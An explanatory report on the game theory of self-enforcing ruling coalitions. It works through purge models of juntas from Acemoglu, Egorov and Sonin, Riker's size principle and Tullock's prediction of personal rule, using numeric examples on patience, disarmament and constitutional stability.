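# Self-enforcing ruling coalitions: which ruling groups last when members expect to be purged

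## Why a ruling group can turn on its own members

A ruling coalition is the set of people who hold power at a given moment and divide its benefits. The standard example is a junta, a small group of officers who govern together after a coup, but a party's inner bureau or a council of regents also qualifies. The theory of self-enforcing ruling coalitions is part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It mainly concerns which ruling groups last when some members could always gang up on the rest.

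If three people sign a contract to run a restaurant and two of them lock out the third, the third can sue. When a group rules a state without independent courts, only its members can enforce their bargain, and they can drop it as soon as enough of them want to. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) builds its theory on this situation by assuming that rulers have no commitment, meaning that they cannot make promises that others can hold them to later.

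Without someone to enforce agreements, members of a ruling group cannot fix their future shares. Two rulers with powers of 1 and 10 may agree to an equal split, but when the time comes to divide, the stronger one will decide differently. Members also cannot make a binding promise to stop purging. Two who have just removed a third may sincerely swear that it was the last time, but the oath will hold only until one of them has both the means and the wish to break it. A written constitution doesn't help unless someone can enforce it.

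### Two older expectations

Rulers face threats from their colleagues as well as from the public. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) lists palace coups and the breakdown of the support coalition alongside mass protests and revolutions. Gordon Tullock, an economist who wrote about dictatorship from the 1970s on, argued that a successful uprising gives everyone a new government, including those who stayed home, while only the participants face the danger. Hardly anyone therefore takes part for the sake of better government alone. The people who act expect an office for themselves, so he concluded that dictators normally fall to coups.

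In *Autocracy* (1987), Tullock expected juntas to shrink to one man. A simple argument supports this: each purge leaves fewer people to share with, someone is always strong enough to carry out the next one, and nobody can credibly promise to stop. Group rule would then be a stage on the way to personal rule. Boix and Svolik (2009) point out that scholars, from Machiavelli to the postwar writers on totalitarianism, long treated the unconstrained rule of one person as the standard type of dictatorship, and that later models, including Tullock's, also assumed a single tyrant.

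The political scientist William Riker proposed a "size principle" in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). It has a strict and a loose version, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* reproduces both. In the strict version, Riker claimed that only minimum winning coalitions occur in games with many players where one side's gain is the other's loss, if players are rational, have perfect information and can make side payments (pay one another for joining). The loose version says that in politics people "create coalitions just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". The intuition is that a surplus member wants a share but adds nothing to the victory.

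Butterworth (1971), in a note on how a coalition's total winnings relate to an individual member's share, reported a difficulty in Riker's derivation of the strict version. A gap in the intuition matters more here. Once the smallest winning coalition has won, it is a group with power, and it contains a smallest winning coalition of its own. Under majority rule and with no exact ties in power, applying the principle repeatedly leaves one man in power, as Tullock expected. (Riker didn't claim this, since he let partners settle payments among themselves.) Neither expectation accounts for members who consider the next purge before agreeing to this one.

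### Power as a number

Acemoglu and colleagues assign each person a positive number for their power, which can represent guns, votes, money or soldiers. A "person" can also be a faction, as long as it acts as one. A coalition's power is the sum of its members' power.

A subgroup can remove the rest if it has more than a certain share of the present coalition's power. That share is the threshold, written α, and it lies somewhere from one half up to, but not including, one. In symbols, a subgroup Y of a coalition X is a winning subcoalition if

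γ(Y) > α × γ(X),

where γ means total power. At α = 1/2, which is majority rule, the subgroup has to outweigh everybody else in the coalition. At α = 2/3 it has to have more than twice the power of everybody else. Since α is never below one half, any two winning subcoalitions have at least one member in common. So if two plots compete, somebody belongs to both of them and can choose.

In a purge, or elimination, a winning subcoalition removes the other members. It may shoot them, exile them or, in a committee, stop inviting them to meetings. Those removed permanently lose their share, and they cannot join a later coalition or help anyone take revenge. The survivors become the new present coalition, and the threshold for winning now applies to their smaller total power. A member who was too weak to act alone before the purge may now have a majority simply because those who balanced his power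 are gone.

The survivors divide a resource of fixed size, and in the simplest version each takes a share in proportion to power, so a member with 3 out of a total of 12 gets a quarter. There is some evidence for this kind of division in coalition governments, where parties get ministries roughly in proportion to the seats they bring. Political scientists call this regularity Gamson's Law after William Gamson, who predicted it in 1961, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite several studies that found it. But those studies are about parliaments, where anybody can count the seats and the losers aren't killed, so they are weak support for a claim about juntas. The argument depends little on the exact proportions. It assumes only that people would rather be in the ruling coalition than out of it, that members prefer a coalition in which they hold a larger share of the total power, and that those who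 are out don't care who rules without them.

### Two members

Suppose a ruling group has two members, A with power 3 and B with power 4, and decisions require a majority of the group's total power. B holds 4 of the 7 units, so it can remove A on its own. It does so, because its share of the resource then rises from 57% to 100%. A cannot prevent this, even if B promised beforehand not to do it.

Under majority rule, a two-person coalition lasts only if its members have exactly equal power, because then neither holds more than half of the total. If their power is unequal, even 100 and 101, the stronger member can purge the weaker.

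### Three members

If C joins with power 5, the total is 12, so a winning subcoalition needs more than 6. No member has that much alone, but any two together do. If all three stay, A gets 25%, B 33% and C 42%. (Acemoglu and colleagues also use the numbers 3, 4 and 5, for three members of a larger group.)

Any two members of the trio can throw out the third and split his share. Whether they will depends on what happens afterwards. All three can work this out in advance by starting from the last stage, a method game theorists call backward induction, without guessing whether the others are decent people. Purges only make a group smaller, so the last stages are the simplest. A lone ruler has nobody left to remove, and in a pair, one member removes the other, as A and B showed. The table shows what each possible pair would lead to (own arithmetic, with shares in proportion to power).

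| Pair that forms | Combined power | Shares while the pair lasts | Who then removes whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, without C | 7 | A 43%, B 57% | B removes A |
| A and C, without B | 8 | A 37.5%, C 62.5% | C removes A |
| B and C, without A | 9 | B 44%, C 56% | C removes B |

Suppose B proposes to A that they purge C. A's share would rise from 25% to 43%, but only until B purged A, who would then have nothing. So A refuses. A also refuses if C proposes purging B, for the same reason. B is stronger than A but weaker than C, so B refuses if C proposes purging A.

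C would join either plot, being the stronger member of any pair, but can't find a partner. Although nobody is loyal, A, the weakest of the three, keeps a quarter of everything because B is afraid to be alone with C, and C can't remove A without B's help. A group like this is self-enforcing, which means that it contains no smaller winning coalition that is itself self-enforcing. The definition refers to itself but isn't circular, because it always refers to smaller groups and so ends at one person.

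Both older expectations fail for 3, 4 and 5. The least powerful winning coalition is A and B, with 7, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that approaches with unrestricted side payments, such as Riker's, would pick it. The disagreement comes down to whether a promise holds. If B could bind himself to leave A with 43% for good, A would accept and C would be out. Since B can't, A stays with C. As for Tullock, his chain of purges would indeed run all the way down to one man if it ever started, and that is why A and B won't start it. (This takes for granted that members care only about where they end up; impatient ones may give Tullock more of what he expected.)

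Acemoglu and colleagues deduce from the arithmetic that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones, but only a count of real juntas can test this prediction.

### When the trio fails

A trio does not always hold together. If C had a power of 8 instead of 5, C would have 8 out of 15, a majority, and would remove both of the others without needing a partner. Under majority rule, a trio can last only if its strongest member is weaker than the other two combined.

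More surprisingly, the trio is also unstable when its members have exactly equal power. If all three have a power of 1, any two can remove the third, and neither of the remaining two can then remove the other. In the earlier case, the weaker member of the pair refused to join the purge, but here neither is weaker, so neither has that reason to refuse. Some two of the three will therefore purge the third, though their power levels don't determine which two. Acemoglu and colleagues mostly set such cases aside by assuming generic powers, meaning that no two different coalitions have exactly the same total. This is reasonable when power comes from guns or money, because exact ties would be very rare. It is less reasonable for a committee in which everyone has one vote, where ties are normal.

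A stricter rule for purges can also hurt the member it would be expected to protect. If the powers of A, B and C stay at 3, 4 and 5 but the threshold rises to two thirds, a winning subcoalition needs more than 8 of the 12 (this is again my own arithmetic). Only B and C together have that, with 9. Once they remove A, either would need more than 6 of the remaining 9 to remove the other, and neither has enough. B can therefore side with C without being purged next, and A, who was safe under bare majority rule, is removed.

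### Where the theory came from, and what it leaves open

The theory appeared as a working paper in December 2006. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin published the journal version, "Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies", in the *Review of Economic Studies* in October 2008. Most later work, by them and by others, addresses something missing from the story of A, B and C.

One can work out the three-member case by hand, but ten members can form 1,023 different coalitions, so larger groups need a general rule. With that rule, one can check whether a group keeps its strongest contender, whom the others often have good reason to remove.

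A's refusal also depends on several assumptions. A cared only about the final result, but a sufficiently impatient A might take 43% now and accept the purge later. A also assumed that B would still be stronger next year, but power can shift. And A assumed that a stronger B would win for certain. When chance decides, as in a truel (a fight among three in which each can shoot at either of the others), strength may just make someone the first target. Backward induction along one particular order of moves may not be the right method either, and the farsighted stable set offers a way to check the answer without fixing who moves when. If members find a way to bind one another, A no longer has that reason to refuse.

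A's refusal takes two steps of reasoning about other people's greed. It is an empirical question whether people or AI agents actually reason this way in elimination games, and whether real regimes show any trace of it. The answers bear on past juntas and on any small group that comes to control advanced AI without an outside power able to hold its members to their promises.

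## Checking whether the strongest contender is kept

In the trio of 3, 4 and 5, B's fear of C kept A safe. Fear can also endanger a strong member. If he would dominate any smaller group, the others have good reason to remove him while they can still do it together. In that case, having more guns makes his position worse.

Finding out when this happens requires the rule for groups of any size. Purges end with the ultimate ruling coalition, which is the least powerful subcoalition that is both winning and self-enforcing, or the whole group if no such subcoalition exists. The least powerful one prevails because anyone who belongs to two winning subcoalitions gets a larger share in the less powerful one.

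### A fourth member of any strength

Suppose a fourth member, whose power D can be any positive number, joins A (3), B (4) and C (5). Majority rule applies, shares are proportional to power, and there are no exact ties. The calculations below are my own, but Acemoglu and colleagues solve the case D = 10 and get the same answer.

The four can't stay together, however much power D has. A, B and C form a trio that lasts, and their combined power of 12 lets them remove D if his power is below 12. If it is above 12, he can remove them. Pairs don't last either, so the survivors are always a trio or one man.

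The fourth member can form a lasting trio with A and B only if B can't outweigh the other two, which requires 4 < 3 + D, so D must be above 1. The condition is the same with B and C (5 < 4 + D), but with A and C, D must be above 2 (5 < 3 + D). If D is below 1, he is too weak to form a lasting trio with any two of the others, and A, B and C purge him.

When D is above 1, A and B can choose their third partner. Their trio weighs 12 with C and 7 + D with the fourth member. They prefer the lighter trio, so they drop C, the strongest of the four, as long as D is below 5. The fourth member then gets D/(7 + D) of the resource, which rises from an eighth just above D = 1 to nearly 42% just below D = 5. A gains too, getting a third of the resource instead of a quarter at D = 2.

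Once D passes 5, a trio of A, B and the fourth member weighs more than 12, so A and B prefer to rule with C, even though the trio with the fourth member would last until D reached 7. The fourth member gets nothing until D passes 12, when he outweighs the other three combined and takes everything.

| Power D of the fourth member | Who remains | His share | What happens to the strongest of the four |
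|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | A, B, C | Nothing | C stays |
| 1 to 5 | A, B, fourth member | D/(7 + D) | C goes |
| 5 to 12 | A, B, C | Nothing | Fourth member goes |
| Above 12 | Fourth member | Everything | Fourth member stays |

The fourth member loses 41% of the resource when his power rises from 4.9 to 5.1. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*, contrast results of this kind with Tullock's account of how a junta shrinks, in which one member starts accumulating power and either ends up ruling alone or fails and is eliminated, after which somebody else tries. The table supports half of this account. A member whose power climbs slowly from 4 towards 13 gives his colleagues a reason to remove him as soon as it passes 5. But the process stops after his removal, because A, B and C are a lasting trio.

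Whether the strongest member survives depends on the others' powers as well as his own. In another example in the 2006 paper, the powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10. The member with 10 stays, although he would be purged if the others had 3, 4 and 5. The members with 2, 4 and 7 could outvote him, 13 to 10, but the member with 7 would then outweigh the other two together and rule alone. The members with 2 and 4 therefore won't help remove him. Instead, the members with 4, 7 and 10 purge the weakest member and form a lasting coalition, since 10 is less than the other two's combined power of 11.

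### A test that needs only addition

Checking every trio is tedious in larger groups, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove a shortcut (Proposition 6 in the journal version, Proposition 9 in the working paper). Under majority rule, if the strongest member has less power than all the others combined, but more than they have without the weakest, then either the whole group lasts or the strongest member is purged. For any other threshold α, the same result holds with both sums multiplied by α/(1 − α), which is 2 when α is two thirds.

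If anyone leaves and the strongest member remains, he outweighs everyone else left and can purge them. So no smaller group that contains him lasts, except him alone. But he can't move directly from the full group to ruling alone, because the others combined outweigh him. Any smaller group that replaces the full one must therefore exclude him.

If the four members have powers 3, 4, 5 and D, the two sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 4 + 5 = 12. The four can't all stay, so the fourth member must go if D is between 9 and 12. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because he already loses his place at 5, and a contender with a power of 8 is therefore removed too.

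The whole group can also last. Under a two-thirds threshold the sums double, to 18 and 24. If D has 20 units, A, B and C hold only 12 of the 32 and can't purge anyone without him. D could purge the others from any smaller group that included him, so none of them will join him in a purge. All four stay, and D keeps 62.5% of the total (own arithmetic).

In Proposition 5 of the journal version, Acemoglu and colleagues also give an example in which the strongest member loses by becoming stronger. Five members have powers of 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21. Of the groups that can win and last, the one with the least total power consists of the members with 2, 20 and 21. It lasts because the strongest member's 21 is less than the other two's combined 22, and he gets 49%. If his power rises to 40, he is stronger than those two combined, so they can no longer rule safely with him. The members with 10, 15 and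 20 then remove both him and the weakest member, and he gets nothing.

An increase to just over 22 would have been enough to get him purged. Proposition 6 doesn't apply to either case, since it covers only powers between 45 and 47 in this group. More surprisingly, he returns to the ruling group before he is strong enough to rule alone. At 44, the members with 10, 15 and 20 have a combined 45, which no longer beats his 44 plus the weakest member's 2. They could remove him with the weakest member's help, but the weakest member refuses because he would be purged next, so all five stay. Above 47, the strongest member takes everything. His share goes from 49% at 21 to nothing at 40, then to 48% at 44 and 100% at 48 (own arithmetic).

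According to the working paper, the strongest member will often lose his place unless he can win alone or is weak enough to fit into a smaller lasting group. This is a good rule of thumb, but at 44 he stays even though neither condition holds, because the other members can't agree on a safe way to remove him.

### The wish to be weak

A contender might want less power if having more can get him removed. In *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*, Acemoglu and colleagues add a fourth member, with power 7.5, to the members with 3, 4 and 5. Those three remove him. If he can first raise or lower his power by up to 4, raising it to 11.5 doesn't save him. But if he lowers it to between 4 and 5, he rules with the members who have 3 and 4, and the member with 5 is removed instead.

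The paper includes a passing remark that no winning coalition containing 7.5 is stable. This is true in the main version of the model, where current members can bring back someone they removed earlier. A trio of 3, 5 and 7.5 wouldn't last there, because 3 and 5 together outweigh 7.5 and would replace him with 4. The remark is wrong when removal is final, as in the basic model and a second version in the same paper. With 4 gone for good, 3, 5 and 7.5 form a stable trio, since 7.5 is less than the combined 8 of the other two. The trio of 4, 5 and 7.5 is also stable.

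The member with 7.5 still loses his place, but for a different reason. The members with 3 and 5 are possible partners, but they get larger shares in the trio of 3, 4 and 5, which weighs 12, than in the trio of 3, 5 and 7.5, which weighs 15.5. The member with 3 gets 25% rather than 19%, and the member with 5 gets 42% rather than 32%. He can therefore win them over by giving up some power.

He does best just under 5, where his share is almost 42%. This advice depends on the limit of 4. If he could add slightly more than 4.5, he would pass 12 and take everything, so disarming suits only a contender who can't reach the top in one move. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves warn that the wish to be weak "is not a general result" and that more power can also help. (Weak contenders can survive for another reason when chance decides the fights, as in truels, where the others may aim at the strongest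 first.)

The example also lets only one member adjust his power. If the member with 5 could adjust his too, he would have reason to drop below the fourth member, who would then have reason to drop lower still. Among four members of similar strength, any three form a lasting coalition, so the strongest is purged. Members would therefore compete to give up guns, unlike Tullock's contenders, who would compete to gain them.

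### Whether anyone would believe it

A contender gives up power so that his colleagues will stop fearing him. In a footnote to the 2006 working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that people may "give up their guns" as a commitment not to overpower the members of some coalition, so that those members will accept them. This can work even in a theory where nobody can make a binding promise about shares, because disarming doesn't rely on a promise. A general can break a vow to leave his tanks in the barracks, but he can't use tanks he has handed over.

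The same paper also covers the case where members can transfer power to one another. Suppose the threshold is one half, the whole group would last as it stands, and its minimum winning coalition has at least three members. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the members of that coalition can redistribute power among themselves so that they become the ultimate ruling coalition and each gains. They conjecture that the result also holds for higher thresholds, but they haven't proved it.

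An example with powers of 2, 3, 6 and 10 illustrates this (own arithmetic). The first three could remove 10 because they have 11 between them, but 6 would then outweigh 2 and 3 together and purge them, so 2 and 3 don't join in. All four stay, and 6 has 29% of the power. If 6 first gives half a unit each to 2 and 3, the three have 2.5, 3.5 and 5. Their total is still 11, but none of them has a majority within the trio, so they remove 10 and form a lasting coalition. The member who gave away power sees his share rise from 29% to 45%, and the other two more than double theirs.

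6 has to hand over the guns before the purge. If he offered to do it afterward, the other two should refuse, because by then he could remove them. If he does it beforehand, they don't have to trust him. This is also more convincing than disarming alone, because the potential victims then hold the guns.

A lone contender who claims to have disarmed has a harder time being accepted, because he may have hidden the weapons he says he destroyed. Suppose the member with 7.5 announces that he has cut his power to D, and A and B therefore purge C. If he recovers his old guns, his 7.5 beats their combined 7 and both lose everything, whereas they would have been safe with C. Let p be the chance that he recovers the guns. A compares a certain share of 3/12 with an expected share of (1 − p) × 3/(7 + D), so A accepts only if p is less than (5 − D)/12, and the condition for B is the same (own arithmetic,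 assuming that they care only about their average share).

At D = 4.9, the contender's preferred level, A and B turn him down if there is even a 1% chance that he is cheating. If he lowers D to 3.5, they tolerate a chance of up to 12.5%, and he still gets a third of the resource. A contender whom others do not fully believe therefore has to give up much more than the basic example suggests.

This doubt is the main objection to expecting voluntary disarmament in real juntas. Much of a junta member's power, such as his skill or the loyalty of officers who once served under him, is impossible to hand over or count. The models also fix each member's power once the game has begun, so nobody can rearm later. If members could rearm, the strongest in a trio with powers of 3, 4 and 4.9 would need only a little more than two extra units to remove the other two, and he would have a strong incentive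 to find them.

Some related evidence comes from Egorov and Sonin's survey, which describes dictators who surround themselves with loyal but incompetent subordinates because competent ones are more likely to betray them. That fits the idea that ability can be a handicap close to power. But those dictators pick people who are already weak, which is much easier than for a strong man to weaken himself and persuade his rivals that he has.

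## Weighing a gain now against a purge later

A member who hands over guns so that his colleagues will keep him gives up something now for safety later. A, the member with power 3, makes a similar choice when he refuses to help B (power 4) purge C (power 5), since B could then purge him. In the basic model, A would get nothing by helping, because the members divide the resource only once, after the last purge. Real rulers draw benefits all along, so A would get 43% of the resource instead of 25% until he was purged himself. He may do better to help B if his own purge is far enough off or if he cares little about the future.

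### A game without a last period

In *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*, Acemoglu and colleagues let the game run forever and give each member his share in every period. Members of the current coalition take turns, in a fixed order, proposing who should rule next. They vote on each proposal one after another, and it passes if its supporters hold more than half of the coalition's power. If every proposal fails, the coalition stays as it is for another period.

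Members value a benefit next period at a fraction β (the discount factor) of the same benefit now, for example 0.9. Each player also loses a small amount whenever the coalition changes, because reorganising a government is inconvenient even for the winners. This loss must be smaller than any difference between the shares a member would get in two different coalitions. For A, B and C, it must stay below about 5% of what ruling alone forever is worth (own arithmetic, like every later figure in this section without a named source). The loss ensures that the game has one predictable outcome.

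Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if members are patient enough, they change the coalition at most once, in the first period, and go straight to the group that will last. That group often has several members, as when A, B and C stay together. The result also holds if purged members can never return.

If β is close enough to zero, meaning that members hardly think beyond the next period, the ruling group always ends up as one person, so Tullock's junta does shrink to one man in this case. In the example of A, B and C, A and B immediately purge C, and B then purges A. The order of proposals doesn't matter. If C goes first and proposes ruling as a pair with A, A votes no because B will make him a better offer later in the same period.

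B, who is neither the strongest nor the weakest, therefore ends up with everything. Impatience can also favour the strongest member. If the fourth member with 7.5 joins the three, patient colleagues remove him, but very impatient ones let him win. The member with 3 gets his largest immediate share by pairing with him, and is then purged next.

### Where A changes his mind

The published results cover very patient and very impatient members and leave open where one kind of behaviour gives way to the other. For three members, simple arithmetic answers this. Suppose that B purges A exactly one period after the two of them have purged C. If A joins, he gets 3/7 for one period and nothing afterwards. If he refuses, he gets 3/12 in every period, which is worth

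3/12 × (1 + β + β² + …) = (3/12) / (1 − β).

He joins if 3/7 is larger than this, which means

β < 1 − 7/12 = 5/12.

A's own power cancels out, so only the pair's power as a fraction of the trio's matters. The smaller that fraction, the more each partner's share grows when the third member is purged, and the more patience it takes to resist the purge. The last column of the table gives the risk that the weaker partner would accept if the second purge were uncertain.

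| Pair | Who goes next | He joins if β is below | Highest risk per period he accepts at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 5/12 (0.42) | 7.9% |
| A and C | A | 1/3 | 5.6% |
| B and C | B | 1/4 | 3.7% |

So the trio holds as long as β is above 5/12. How demanding that is depends on the length of a period, which is the time B needs before he can strike again and could be a week or ten years. If A values next year at 0.9 of this year, he accepts B's offer once he expects to last more than about eight years in the pair. If purges take that long to organise, a trio can break up even though all its members are quite patient from year to year.

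The cost of change, however, makes joining less attractive. If each purge costs 1% of the value of ruling alone forever, the limit for A and B falls from 0.42 to 0.38. Joining is also less attractive if being purged is worse than the model assumes. The model gives a purged member zero, as if he only lost power. If A thinks being purged is as bad as ruling alone is good, which seems fair if purged members are shot, he joins only when β is below 1/8.

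The limit also depends on how members divide the resource. If they split it equally, any pair that purges the third member raises each of its own shares from a third to a half, so the limit is 1/3 for all three pairs.

### When the second purge is uncertain

B may not strike immediately, or ever. Let r be the chance, in each period, that B purges A from the pair. A's place in the pair is then worth (3/7) / (1 − β(1 − r)), and he joins if

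r < (12/7 − 1) × (1 − β)/β.

At β = 0.9 the right-hand side is about 8%. At that risk, A would last twelve to thirteen periods on average, with 43% instead of 25% in each, and the offer would be barely worth taking. At β = 0.99 he refuses if the risk is above 0.7%, so a very patient member must be almost certain of his partner before he joins a purge.

B could try to compensate A for the danger by offering more than 3/7. Egorov and Sonin's survey describes the related selectorate theory of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2003), in which supporters stay with a leader because they don't know whether a challenger would include them in his coalition. The challenger therefore has to offer them a premium. If β = 0.9 and the risk is 20% per period, B would have to give A 70% of the resource for as long as the pair lasts. If the risk is above one third, even the whole resource isn't enough.

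If B's power grows, r rises. Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, models a ruler who gets opportunities over time to grab more power, which makes power-sharing agreements fragile. Power may also depend on how the members divide the benefits, because money buys soldiers. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* finds that self-enforcement can fail when power changes with each member's share. A leader may also keep r above zero on purpose. Egorov and Sonin cite a result by Roger Myerson (2015) that randomised purges, combined with rewards for service, give an autocrat's supporters the best incentives.

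r is lower mainly when somebody would stop B. In a model of ruling parties by Gehlbach and Keefer (2011), which Egorov and Sonin also discuss, party members learn when the leadership expropriates one of their own and have reason to protect each other. That can help the members of a large party, but it doesn't help A in the pair, because the only other insider is B and A has just helped to remove C, who could have protected him.

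### If the excluded keep their votes

The outcome changes if C loses his office but keeps his vote. Acemoglu and colleagues alter one rule of the game so that a proposal needs more than half of the power of all the original players, including those outside the ruling coalition. This version is meant for legislatures, where a party that leaves the government still votes.

A and B now form a lasting ruling pair. If B proposes to rule alone, he has only his own 4 votes out of 12. A votes against him, and so does C, who would stay out of power either way but dislikes the cost of another change. C can't break up the pair by offering to rule with one of its members, since A would get 3/8 with him instead of 3/7, and B would get 4/9 instead of 4/7. A no longer needs patience or trust to accept B's offer, because C's remaining votes reduce r to zero.

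In general, the minimum winning coalition forms in the first period and stays, whether members are very patient or very impatient (Proposition 4). This is Riker's size principle, which requires that the losers can still vote. Tullock's prediction of a single ruler instead requires insiders who don't look ahead.

It also follows that a ruling coalition without such a rule has at least as much total power as one with it, and more whenever the two differ. Acemoglu and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical because it makes dictatorships look more inclusive than democracies. They warn against reading too much into it, since a junta usually starts from a much smaller set of candidates than a parliament does. The more powerful coalition needn't contain the less powerful one. When the fourth member has power 7.5, the lasting group is 3, 4 and 5 if the excluded lose their votes, and 3 and 7.5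 if they keep them.

C's motive in the example is thin. He protects A only because he dislikes change, and if change cost nothing he wouldn't care whether A stayed. But the mechanism itself seems realistic, because in a struggle over power, keeping a vote can simply mean keeping one's soldiers. A dismissed general whose regiment still obeys him can influence the next purge, and a dead one can't. (Councils and parties may be able to give members such a lasting say on purpose.)

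### Members who misjudge their position

A refuses to purge C because he knows that he would be next. If he instead thinks he has a chance m of being the one to remove B, then at β = 0.9 he joins when m is above 23%, and B joins when he puts his own chance above 31%. Two members who expect an even final contest would therefore both rationally purge C. Patience does little to prevent this, because a patient member also places a high value on ruling alone for the rest of his life.

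This is a serious weakness, because the trio's stability depends on its members being able to predict who would win the fight they are avoiding. If they can't, a sure quarter of the resource is less attractive than a fair chance of all of it.

The prospect of death restores some of the stability. If being purged is as bad as ruling alone is good, A needs about a 62% chance of winning and B about 65%. These add up to more than 100%, so the two would join forces only if at least one of them were overconfident. But overconfidence isn't rare among people who take part in coups. Egorov and Sonin quote an estimate by the political scientist Milan Svolik that coups deposed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. This is consistent with the theory, in which patient members also remove a strong colleague when a safe smaller group is available, but it suggests that plotters have often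 found partners.

### Fear that someone else will move first

A might also join B because he expects B and C to purge him if he doesn't. Let q be the chance in each period that A loses his place in the trio. The highest r he accepts in the pair then rises by 12/7 of q. At β = 0.9 and q = 5%, he accepts a risk of up to 16.5% per period with B, compared with 8% when q = 0. Even a perfectly patient A joins B if his risk in the pair is less than 1.7 times his risk in the trio.

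A's fear of being purged has no basis in the model, because a patient B won't help C purge A. So A should be afraid only if he doubts B's patience or judgment, or thinks B doubts A's. If B hears that A is nervous, B has a reason to be nervous too, and a plot nobody wanted may start to look like the safest course.

Acemoglu and colleagues exclude such spirals by considering only strategies that depend on the present coalition and not on its past. This simplification is common, but as Egorov and Sonin explain, such strategies can't capture any dependence on history. However, if players can respond to the whole past and are patient enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, and the theory predicts little. The simplification is harmless in the pair of A and B, because with C dead nobody is left to punish B for breaking an oath. In a larger group, the survivors might remember who broke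 an oath and punish them.

### Unequal and hidden patience

In the model, everyone has the same β, and all the members know it. In a real group, β would differ between members, and whether the trio lasts would depend on the patience of particular members. C's patience doesn't matter, because he would never be the next to go. If A's β is below 5/12, he joins B and the trio falls, however patient the other two are. If only B is impatient, with a β below 1/4, he would rather have A as a partner, but a patient A turns him down, so B goes with C and loses everything a period later.

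The strongest member should therefore worry most about how much the weakest one values the future. A member who is old or sick, or who expects the regime to collapse soon, has less reason to protect his place because he doesn't expect to hold it for long. If A has a β of 0.9 but thinks there is a 54% chance in each period that the regime will fall and leave him with nothing, he acts as if his β were just under 5/12. C can't observe A's expectations directly, and A has good reason to hide them, since C would otherwise have time to look for a partner of his own.

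## When power may shift later

Purging a colleague is one way rulers change who makes later decisions. A king can also call a parliament, a party can admit new members, and a junta can share office with civilians. People may therefore reject an arrangement they would like because they expect others to use it to reach one they would hate, much as A rejects a pair with B.

### Arrangements that decide their successors

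Kevin Roberts studied this problem in *Dynamic Voting in Clubs* (1999). In his model, the members of a club vote on whether to admit or exclude people, and the resulting members vote on the next change. A member who would like a slightly larger club has to consider whether the newcomers would let in still more people. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin generalised the problem in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012).

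The model has a finite set of states. Each state is a complete arrangement, such as a constitution or a list of members, that determines what each person gets per period and which groups can move everyone to another state. In the elimination game, a state is the coalition still in power, and the groups that can change it are its winning subcoalitions. The model makes three mild assumptions about power: adding people to a group never removes its power to change the state, a group and the people outside it can't both have that power, and everyone together always has it.

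The theory also requires preferences that don't cycle. Suppose A, B and C have one vote each and divide a sum of money by majority, starting from an even split between A and B. B and C prefer to give two thirds to B and one third to C. A and C then prefer to give one third to A and two thirds to C. But A and B prefer the original even split to that, so no division lasts.

The 2012 paper rules out such circles with two conditions. First, a sequence of changes, each of which the people in power at the time want, must never lead back to its start. Second, the preferences of the people in power in a given state must not form a circle among the alternatives they prefer to that state. Purges always meet the first condition, because a coalition that only loses members can't return to an earlier one.

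Without circles, one can sort the states one at a time. At least one state must be such that nobody with the power to change it wants to leave, and this state is stable. One then goes through the others in an order that puts each state after all those that its power-holders would prefer to it. The rule at each step is:

x is unstable if some group with the power to change x prefers a *stable* state y to x; otherwise x is stable.

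The procedure always gives the same list of stable states, which is also a stable set as game theorists define the term. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient people end up in one of these states and stay there. If there are also no ties between the alternatives, the starting point determines which state they reach.

### An autocrat who would like to reform

The 2012 paper opens with an elite that can choose between absolute monarchy, constitutional monarchy and democracy. The payoffs in the table below are invented for illustration, and the calculations about the autocrat are this report's own. The autocrat does best under constitutional monarchy with a limited franchise, perhaps because property owners invest more when a parliament protects them, and he can tax the proceeds.

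| Arrangement | Who decides on the next step | Autocrat's payoff per period | Middle class's payoff per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | Autocrat | 4 | 1 |
| Limited franchise | Middle class | 6 | 4 |
| Full democracy | Middle class | 1 | 5 |

Democracy is stable because the middle class holds power there and prefers no other arrangement. The limited franchise is unstable because the middle class would use it to bring in democracy. The autocrat prefers the limited franchise to autocracy, but he stays with autocracy because the limited franchise would lead to democracy, which he likes less. Autocracy is therefore stable too, though it wouldn't be if the limited franchise were stable.

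This leaves both sides worse off. The autocrat gets 4 instead of 6, and the middle class gets 1 instead of 4. The autocrat would grant the limited franchise if the middle class could commit to going no further.

This assumes a patient autocrat. If he reforms, he gets 6 for one period and 1 in every later period. He prefers this to 4 in every period if

6 + β/(1 − β) > 4/(1 − β),

which simplifies to β < 2/5. An autocrat with β below 0.4 grants the franchise and loses the rest one period later. To an outside observer this looks like a planned, gradual opening, although he never wanted the second step.

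The middle class may also need time to turn the limited franchise into democracy. If it succeeds with probability p in each period, the autocrat reforms when p is below 2(1 − β)/(3β), which is about 7% at β = 0.9. At that probability, the limited franchise would last thirteen or fourteen periods on average.

### Adding shocks

The 2012 theory assumes that people are patient and that nobody's power or payoff changes unless they move to another state themselves. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2015) drop both restrictions in *Political Economy in a Changing World*. Wars, economic crises or lucky breaks can change what people get in a state and who controls it, and people take this into account however patient they are.

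In exchange they assume more about preferences. One must be able to line up the players, for example from left to right, and the states as well. If i stands to the right of j, and state x to the right of state y, then

u_i(x) − u_i(y) ≥ u_j(x) − u_j(y),

where u is the payoff per period. In other words, people further right gain more, or lose less, from any move to the right. Economists call this property increasing differences. The autocrat and the middle class satisfy it. In a move from democracy to the limited franchise he gains 5 and the middle class loses 1, and in a further move to autocracy he loses 2 and the middle class loses 3. A second assumption concerns power. The median player, whose support decides a vote, may not stand further left in a state that lies further right.

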